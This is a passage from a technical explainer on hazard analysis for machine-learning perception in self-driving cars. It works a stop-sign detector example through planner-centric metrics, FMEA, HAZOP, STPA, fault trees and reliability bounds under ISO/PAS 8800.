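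A small amount of dependence would change the result. Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, heavy spray blinds both the camera and the lidar. This alone would make the probability of failure about nine times the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case, so the test would probably miss it.

For the stop-sign car, a map protects against fog better than a second camera does, because fog does not affect the map. But a map made with a similar camera and detector may omit the faded signs that the car also misses, so engineers should check how the mapmaker located signs.

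### Metrics that weight errors by their effect

Mean average precision counts a missed sign on a side road the same as a missed sign on the car's path. Several researchers have proposed metrics that give more weight to errors that affect driving.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure how much a detector's errors change the output of a planner, the software that decides where the car goes. They give a learned planner the true objects in a scene, then the detected ones. Each time, the planner assigns probabilities to the car's possible future positions. The metric, called PKL, adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities over the next few seconds:

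$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$P$ is the planner's probability distribution over actions given the true objects, and $Q$ is its distribution given the detected ones. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. Suppose the planner, given a stop sign ahead, assigns a probability of 0.9 to stopping and 0.1 to driving on. If the detector misses the sign, the planner assigns 0.2 and 0.8 instead, and the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.8) \approx 1.15$. If the detector misses a sign on a side road and the planner's probabilities stay the same, the divergence is zero.

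Philion and colleagues selected scenes in which PKL and standard metrics rated the detections differently, and people agreed with PKL in 79% of cases. This supports PKL's ratings of individual errors, but human opinion is not evidence about collisions.

*The Efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to all entries in a detection competition on the nuScenes driving dataset. PKL scores were only somewhat correlated with mean average precision, so the two metrics can rank detectors differently. The two metrics also responded differently to traffic density, the car's speed and bends in the road.

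Other metrics use collision risk directly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) accounts for an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and for the damage a collision could cause. Such a metric does not need a planner, but someone has to choose each factor's weight.

#### Dependence on the planner

A planner-based metric can rank detectors differently when the planner changes. Suppose one detector misses distant signs but reliably finds them at 40 metres, while another finds distant signs but occasionally misses a sign completely. If the planner slows down before every junction, the first detector is safer because the car can still stop after a late detection. If the planner approaches junctions at 72 km/h, the first detector causes hard braking or overshooting at nearly every stop sign, and the second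 may look better.

The planner's own faults also affect the PKL score. If the planner ignores stop signs, failing to detect one will not change its plan, and PKL will score a dangerous error as harmless. PKL measures how much a plan changes, not whether the change is dangerous, so an error that makes the car drive more cautiously can score as badly as one that makes it drive through a junction without stopping.

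The evaluation's dependence on the planner is partly an advantage for a manufacturer that builds both the detector and the planner, because the safety impact of an error depends on how the car's planner responds to it. But the manufacturer has to repeat the evaluation whenever it changes the planner. A supplier that sells one detector to several manufacturers cannot give a single score that holds for all of them. It could instead report misses by distance, duration and type of sign, so that each manufacturer can work out how they would affect the safety of its own car.

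## Using the classes in hazard analysis

A supplier can find out why its detector misses stop signs, but it can't tell which misses endanger people, because that depends on the rest of the car. The manufacturer knows the rest of the car but not how the detector was trained. The automotive standards therefore divide the analysis between the vehicle level and the AI level, and engineers use the root-cause and safety-impact classifications to pass results between the two levels.

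### Two levels of analysis

At the vehicle level, engineers identify hazards and derive requirements such as SR1, following ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 and the published edition both exclude hazard analysis and risk analysis from their scope, in the same words.

The AI-level analysis in clause 13 starts from the requirements passed down from the vehicle level. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it aims to find faults and AI errors that could violate an AI safety requirement, identify their causes, and develop measures to prevent or mitigate them. The measures can change the model, the dataset, the development process or the requirement itself.

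Part of the clause covers errors found in testing. According to Skoglund and colleagues, analysts usually respond to a failed test by first estimating the effect on safety, then looking for the root cause, and finally choosing measures that prevent, detect or control it. The first two steps are the classifications by safety impact and root cause. If the detector misses signs in dense fog throughout the approach to a junction, the analysts record that the car may enter the junction without stopping, trace the misses to a shortage of foggy images and ask for more.

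Sometimes developers cannot resolve an insufficiency at the AI level. Skoglund and colleagues give three possible reasons: suitable data may be hard to find, the model may not generalise to new conditions, or the evidence may be too weak to support a safety claim. The developers then report the insufficiency to the vehicle level, where engineers can restrict the operating conditions, add a different sensor or algorithm, or build in redundancy.

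Abbaspour and colleagues analyse one hazard at both levels: hands-off driving on a road that the car mistakes for a motorway. They use a cause tree, a diagram that traces a collision back to its possible causes, to show how a problem in what the model has learned could contribute. This leads them to a system requirement to check the car's location with diverse sensing procedures, from which they derive nine requirements for the learned module.

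Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the hardest step is already done, which is converting the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They argue that no such conversion is available for cars at automation level 3, in which drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over. Similarly, SR1 in Hawkins's use case depends on a tolerable number of missed signs, which he does not give.

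### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways in which a component can go wrong. For each one, they record the cause, the effect on the system and a suitable measure. Here are some possible entries for the stop-sign detector:

| Error | Root cause | Safety impact | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box for a sign in dense fog, for the whole approach | Training data: no images of dense fog | The car may enter the junction without stopping | Collect images and retrain; keep the car out of dense fog until then |
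| No box for a sign half covered in snow, for the whole approach | Specification: no mention of snow | The car may enter the junction without stopping | Add snow to the requirements, or exclude it from the domain |
| Distant signs score just below the threshold | Inference: conversion to 8 bits lowered the scores | Late detection, with hard braking at higher speeds | Test the converted model and set a new threshold |
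| A box for an advertising board, for several seconds | Model building: the loss function gives false detections too little weight | Sudden braking in front of other traffic | Change the weights in the loss function and retrain |
| No box in one frame | Not investigated | None, because the database keeps the sign | Count such misses |

Analysts usually rate each entry for severity, frequency and the chance that someone will detect the problem in time. The safety impact determines the severity. The root cause affects the chance of detection, so the fog and snow entries should get different detection ratings even though their impact is the same. A test set that follows the specification should contain fog and may reveal the misses in fog, but it will not contain snow.

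The last entry shows why analysts should assess a fault's impact before they look for its cause. Finding out why the detector missed one frame could take dozens of training runs, and the answer would not make the car safer.

FMEA is particularly good for finding small errors that nobody would at first connect with an accident. An engineer who starts from a collision may never think of the conversion to 8 bits, but will find it by going through the detector's processing step by step.

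Skoglund and colleagues reasoned in a similar way about a learned estimator of battery charge. They treated it as a sensor and took the typical failure modes of sensors from ISO 26262: out-of-range values, constant offsets, stuck values and oscillation. A simple monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimator's output to prevent the battery from overheating. They assigned each protective measure to either the monitor or the estimator. If the monitor cannot intervene in every failure mode, safety still depends partly on the estimator.

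The same list is useful for the stop-sign detector. An offset corresponds to a misplaced sign, and an oscillating value to a sign that appears and disappears from frame to frame. A stuck value is easier to overlook. If the camera freezes, the detector keeps processing the same frame, and its bounding boxes look normal while the car keeps moving.

The weakness of FMEA is that analysts consider one error at a time. To record the impact of a missed sign, they have to assume that the map check either works, making the miss harmless, or fails, making the miss dangerous. Under either assumption, the analysis leaves out how often a missed sign and a failed map check occur together.

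### Guide words

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists divides a system into parts, called nodes, and combines each node's attributes with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late". For a pipe in a chemical plant, combining "no" with "flow" would prompt the team to ask what could stop the flow and what would happen if it stopped. Working through the list makes the team consider deviations it might otherwise miss.

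The words also work on information. In this table, one column applies them to the detector's output and the other to a step in its development:

| Guide word | Boxes sent to the object database | Collection of training images |
|---|---|---|
| No | No box for a visible sign | No images of dense fog |
| More | Several boxes for one sign | Far more images from one town than from any other |
| Part of | A box around only half of a sign | Rainy images only from daytime |
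| Other than | A give-way label on a stop sign | German streets instead of British ones |
| Late | A box that arrives after the car should have braked | Images older than the latest changes to the roads |

Deviations in the output are errors, which the team can classify by safety impact. Deviations in image collection are possible root causes. A team that applies the words only to the finished car will find the errors but may miss many of their causes.

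#### A method with three levels

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, developed a guide-word method that includes the machine-learning life cycle. They applied it to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. The method, HILLS, divides the system into three levels:

- The system level includes the user, the hardware and the transmission of data.
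- The life-cycle level covers the collection, labelling and pre-processing of data, the choice of hyperparameters, and deployment.
- The inner level contains the layers of the network. In a network of up to five layers each layer is a node, and in larger networks a node is a block of layers.

Qi and colleagues gave some guide words new meanings. "Less", which had meant too little water in a pipe, now means too little data, and "part of" now refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also added words such as "incapable", for data that nobody can label, and "perturbed", for data that an attacker has changed.

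One hazard at the system level is an erratic trajectory, which can occur when the detector misclassifies an object. At the life-cycle level, labelling mistakes or incomplete data could make the detector inaccurate. At the inner level, possible causes include too few layers and an excessive learning rate. Qi and colleagues call problems at the two lower levels latent hazards, because they cannot cause physical harm until hardware acts on them. Most of these latent hazards are faults or functional insufficiencies in the terminology of the cause-and-effect chain.

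The nodes correspond fairly well to the classes of root cause. Collection and labelling belong to training data, hyperparameters and layers to model building, and deployment to inference. But none of the eleven nodes in the HILLS table covers the writing of requirements, so a team using HILLS could record the missing fog images and never discover that the requirements lack a visibility range. A team could correct this by adding the domain definition as a node. The phrase "part of the operating conditions" would then prompt someone to ask which conditions were missing.

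Linking the levels is harder. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for a causal connection where two levels have the same guide word or related ones, such as "no" and "part of". They acknowledge that different experts may choose different words for the same problem. A shared word is also weak evidence of a causal connection. "No box" is connected to "no images of fog", but may not be connected to "no record of who labelled the images".

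With this method, a team can stop before the inner level if measures at higher levels deal with every hazard. For example, acoustic guidance can keep the underwater vehicle on course when the camera sends no data, whatever the reason. Stopping early saves work, but it is safe only if the cause of the camera's failure does not also affect the acoustic system.

The example from Qi and colleagues shows that a team can use HILLS to find plausible causes that an analysis of the finished vehicle would miss. They did not measure whether HILLS reveals more hazards than an ordinary HAZOP.

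#### Guide words for written requirements

Teams can also apply guide words to requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues require their location module to stay accurate when the satellite position is off by up to five metres. The module must check every ten minutes whether the position has drifted by more than ten metres. A separate check must raise an alert if the position drifts by more than three metres in 30 seconds.

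"More" and "slower" reveal a gap between these requirements. If the position drifts by one metre a minute, the error reaches seven metres after seven minutes. That is more than the five metres the model must tolerate but too little to trigger the ten-metre check, and the drift in any 30 seconds is only half a metre. The camera or radar might disagree with the satellite position and lower the module's confidence, but no requirement guarantees this. Each requirement looks reasonable on its own, and an error in this gap would have its root cause in the specification.

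### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the commands that control a system. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 contains an example of STPA. According to the headings in ISO's draft, analysts define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, look for scenarios that could cause them, and then choose safety measures.

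For the stop-sign car, the control structure is a loop. The decision component sends a braking command to the actuators, the car slows down, and the camera, detector and object database report the new situation to the decision component. STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The car does not brake for a stop sign that applies to it |
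| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The car brakes for an advertising board on a fast road |
| The controller gives it at the wrong time | The car brakes when it is already too close to stop |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes before it has stopped |

The last example can occur without any error by the detector. As the car approaches the line, the sign passes out of the camera's view, so the detector correctly reports no sign. The object database has limited capacity, so it deletes the sign's entry after a second without a new detection. With no record of a stop sign, the decision component releases the brakes and lets the car roll into the junction.

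An FMEA of the detector would not include this case, because the detector has not failed. A HAZOP team might find it by applying "early" to the deletion of database entries, if the database was one of its nodes. In STPA, analysts find it directly by asking what happens if braking ends too soon. The root cause is in the specification of the database, which should have required it to keep a stop sign's entry until the car has stopped at the line.

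Other scenarios lead back to the detector. For example, the car may fail to brake because the detector missed the sign and the database therefore never received it. STPA analysts who treat the detector as a single box may stop there. With the root-cause classes, they can go on to ask whether the requirements covered the condition in which the detector missed the sign, whether the images contained that condition, whether the network could learn it, and whether the car runs the model that the developers tested.

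People can also be part of the control structure. In the January 2026 school-bus incident in Austin, the remote assistant acted as a controller by telling the Waymo car that the bus had no active signals. An analyst who had included the assistant in the control structure could have asked in advance what would happen if the assistant gave a wrong answer.

Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to conduct and explain than STPA, and they leave applying STPA to learned components for later work. STPA also requires a model of the whole control loop, which a supplier of detectors may not have, so it suits the vehicle level better than the AI level.

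### Fault trees and shared causes

Analysts build a fault tree downwards from one unwanted event, connecting it to its causes through gates. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. Unlike an FMEA, a fault tree therefore covers combinations of causes.

Suppose the unwanted event is that the car loses a stop sign, meaning that neither the detector nor the map reports it. The tree has an AND gate with two branches:

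- The detector misses the sign throughout the approach. As in the earlier persistence calculation, this happens for 5% of signs.
- The map check fails, which happens for 1% of signs.

If the two are independent, the probability of losing a sign is:

$$P(\text{lost}) = 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$$

The car loses 5 signs in 10,000. Independence seems plausible because a camera and a map have little in common technically.

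Now suppose that a tenth of the missed signs stand at junctions that the road authority has recently altered. It has mounted the signs there on yellow boards, which do not appear in the older training images, so the detector misses them. The mapmaker also surveyed these junctions before the alterations, so the map has no stop signs there either. For these signs the map check always fails, and for the other missed signs it still fails 1% of the time:

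$$P(\text{lost}) = 0.05 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.00545$$

The car now loses about 55 signs in 10,000, eleven times as many. The map has become slightly worse overall, but that explains very little of the increase. If the map still lacked exactly 100 signs in 10,000, and half of them were at the altered junctions, the car would lose about 52.

#### How the root cause reveals the connection

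A fault tree that stops at "detector misses the sign" gives no reason to doubt the first calculation. The connection becomes visible when analysts divide the missed signs by root cause. With invented figures for 10,000 signs, of which the detector misses 500, the result could look like this:

| Root cause of the misses | Missed by the detector | Also absent from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: too few images of faded signs | 300 | 3 |
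| Inference: conversion to 8 bits | 150 | 1.5 |
| Training data: images older than the altered junctions | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 54.5 |

The conversion to 8 bits cannot affect a map, so it is reasonable to assume that misses caused by the conversion are independent of map errors. Misses caused by old training images may not be, because the mapmaker's data may also predate the junction. If it does, the analysts should draw "survey older than the junction" as a single event that leads to both branches.

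Analysts can use the class to decide what to ask about, but they still have to find the specific cause. In this example, the faded signs and the map both belong under training data but share no cause.

The table also changes the developers' priorities. Correcting all 300 misses of faded signs would prevent only 3 lost signs per 10,000, while correcting the 50 misses at altered junctions would prevent 50. Making the map ten times as reliable everywhere except at the altered junctions would prevent about four.

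Separate tests of the detector and the map would not reveal the problem, since each could pass with the expected failure rate. A test of both together would reveal it only if it used current roads. In 1,000 signs sampled from those roads, the testers could expect five or six losses instead of at most one. Recordings from the same period as the training images and the map would not include the altered junctions.

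Under the 2026 requirements from Abbaspour and colleagues, the car must synchronise its map with a central server every day. If it has gone 24 hours without an update, it may not drive in full autonomous mode until it receives one or checks its location with a stored dataset. This keeps the car from using an outdated copy, but it does not ensure that the mapmaker has surveyed the junction, so a car could synchronise every day with a map that was eleven months out of date.

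Shared causes matter even when they are rare. If only one missed sign in a hundred were at an altered junction, the car would lose about 10 signs in 10,000, twice as many as the independent calculation gives. Fault trees help analysts notice such combinations, but only if they have already identified the unwanted event and put its causes in the tree. Applying the guide word "late" to data collection is one way to find this shared cause.

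### From guide words to a reliability target

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined guide words and fault trees in a project on an underwater vehicle. The vehicle inspects assets such as pipelines and power cables and avoids obstacles before returning to its dock. The researchers tested it in a simulator with six kinds of object, including a pipe, a gas tank and an oil barrel.

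They began with properties that a successful mission must have. The vehicle must recognise every asset it is supposed to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from assets and dock safely. They then worked through these steps:

1. In a HAZOP, they examined the data that passes from the object detector to the path planner. "Wrong value" led them to misclassification, which could cause erratic navigation or a collision with an asset.
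2. They turned this entry into a chain of events that starts with the misclassification and ends with the vehicle too close to an asset. A HAZOP table often lists several causes and several consequences together, so it does not show which cause leads to which consequence.
3. They combined such chains into a fault tree by adding gates where several events can contribute to the next one.
4. They proposed assigning a tolerable probability to the event at the top of the tree, and working down to the highest misclassification rate that would still be acceptable.

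Dong and colleagues count only misclassifications that affect safety, so their misclassification rate already depends on a classification by safety impact. For example, confusing two objects may not matter if the vehicle has to keep the same distance from both.

The paper does not arrive at a numerical target for the vehicle. It proposes comparing the vehicle with human divers or the operators of remote-controlled vehicles, but reports too little data on how often people make mistakes in this work. Other principles it mentions, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, do not give a number either.

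Working down the tree is simple once someone has set the top figure. Suppose the manufacturer of the stop-sign car tolerates 10 lost signs in 10,000. If the map fails independently for 1% of signs, the detector may miss up to 10% of them, since $0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. If a tenth of the missed signs are also absent from the map, the limit is:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.009$$

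The detector must then miss no more than 0.9% of signs. A supplier given the 10% target could meet it and still deliver a detector that misses eleven times as many signs as is acceptable for this car.

Dong and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, including stop signs. They trained one detector normally and another on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. The second detector's mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss of this size can make a detector less reliable overall. A measure against one root cause can therefore create another, so analysts need to repeat the hazard analysis after a change.

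Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, call Dong and colleagues' approach innovative and practical but criticise it for concentrating on the design stage and not fully covering monitoring after release or models that continue to learn. Analysts also have to fill in the argument templates and reliability models by hand, which becomes difficult in a vehicle with many learned components.

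### Whether the probabilities mean anything

All these calculations treat the detector's 5% like the failure rate of a hardware part. One could object that such figures are guesses when the cause is systematic. Memory chips fail at random times, so a manufacturer can count the failures among thousands of identical chips. But if a specification omits snow, every car built to it has the same fault. An analyst who writes "probability 0.01" beside "the specification omits a condition" is only stating an opinion, and multiplying that figure by another number makes it look like a measurement.

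#### Operational profiles

One reply is that the fault is fixed but the road is not. A detector that always misses snow-covered signs fails at random from the car's point of view, because nobody knows when the next snow-covered sign will appear. What matters is how often each kind of input occurs in use, which engineers call the operational profile. Dong and colleagues define the probability of misclassification as:

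$$\lambda = \int_X I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

$X$ is the set of all possible inputs. $I(x)$ is 1 if the model misclassifies input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $Op(x)$ is the probability density of that input in operation. O'Brien's formula for a new driving region applies the same idea to a few broad contexts instead of individual inputs.

To estimate $\lambda$, Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the share of misclassified inputs in each cell, and weight it by how often inputs from that cell occur (the operational profile). In an artificial example with 62,500 cells, the average share was 0.30% with equal weights and 0.49% with the operational profile. The second figure is higher because the model made its mistakes where inputs were most common. The same model misclassified 1.8% of an ordinary test set, so the result depends heavily on how one samples the inputs.

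Images have far too many possible values for this. For the underwater vehicle, the researchers compressed each 256-by-256-pixel image to eight numbers, estimated the profile from those numbers and examined a random selection of small regions. They also had to assume that the collected images represented actual use and that successive inputs were independent. Video frames of the same sign are not independent, so the stop-sign developers would again have to count signs instead of frames.

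The reply works well for rain, fog or faded signs, which testers can look for and count, but not for a condition nobody has thought of, because the sample contains no images of it and the estimated profile gives it almost no weight. Most of these unforeseen conditions are specification insufficiencies, so the objection remains strongest for that class.

#### Upper bounds

Engineers can also replace an estimate with a limit that the true value is unlikely to exceed. If the detector misses 500 of 10,000 signs and the map lacks 100, the car can miss at most 100. This limit does not assume that the two fail independently. It is 20 times as high as the estimate that does, but separate tests of the detector and the map cannot justify a lower limit.

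If the manufacturer tolerates only 10 lost signs in 10,000, it needs direct evidence that the failures seldom coincide. Testing about 3,000 different signs without losing any would give 95% confidence that the loss rate is within this limit, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. The testers would have to choose signs as cars encounter them, including those at new junctions.

Stricter targets soon become impractical. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of one undesired event per million kilometres. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would have to record about three million kilometres without such an event. If the system changes in the meantime, the manufacturer cannot simply add the kilometres driven before the change to those driven after it.

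A statistical bound can also be wrong because it was miscalculated. In the artificial example, Dong and colleagues report a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. The usual normal approximation adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the mean, which would give a bound of about 0.009. The published bound matches the mean plus 1.96 times the variance itself. Either the variance column actually contains standard deviations, or the bound is much too tight, which someone copying it into a fault tree would have no reason to suspect.

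#### Qualitative arguments

A third option is to argue for safety without a number where no sound number exists. ISO/PAS 8800 states in its introduction that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible for such a wide range of applications. It focuses instead on principles for building a safety argument for each project, and includes a separate subclause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

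Chen and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers list possible counterarguments to each safety claim and must either answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. For example, the developers of the stop-sign car might claim that the map includes the signs the detector misses. A counterargument is that the map and the detector could both predate a change to the junction. The developers could answer it by having the mapmaker survey altered junctions before they open, or by making the car slow down wherever the camera image does not match the map.

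Neither answer requires a probability for the shared cause. A reviewer can check whether the surveys take place and whether the car slows down. But developers can only answer counterarguments that someone has raised. To search for counterarguments more systematically, Chen and colleagues divide development into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment) and examine each under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

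A confidently worded qualitative argument can hide how large a risk is. For example, the statement "The map provides a second source of information" is true whether the car loses 5 signs in 10,000 or 55. The developers should therefore use measured rates for known conditions, such as faded signs, and upper bounds where they cannot rule out a shared cause. For possible omissions from the specification, they should record the counterarguments and the answers to them instead of inventing a probability.
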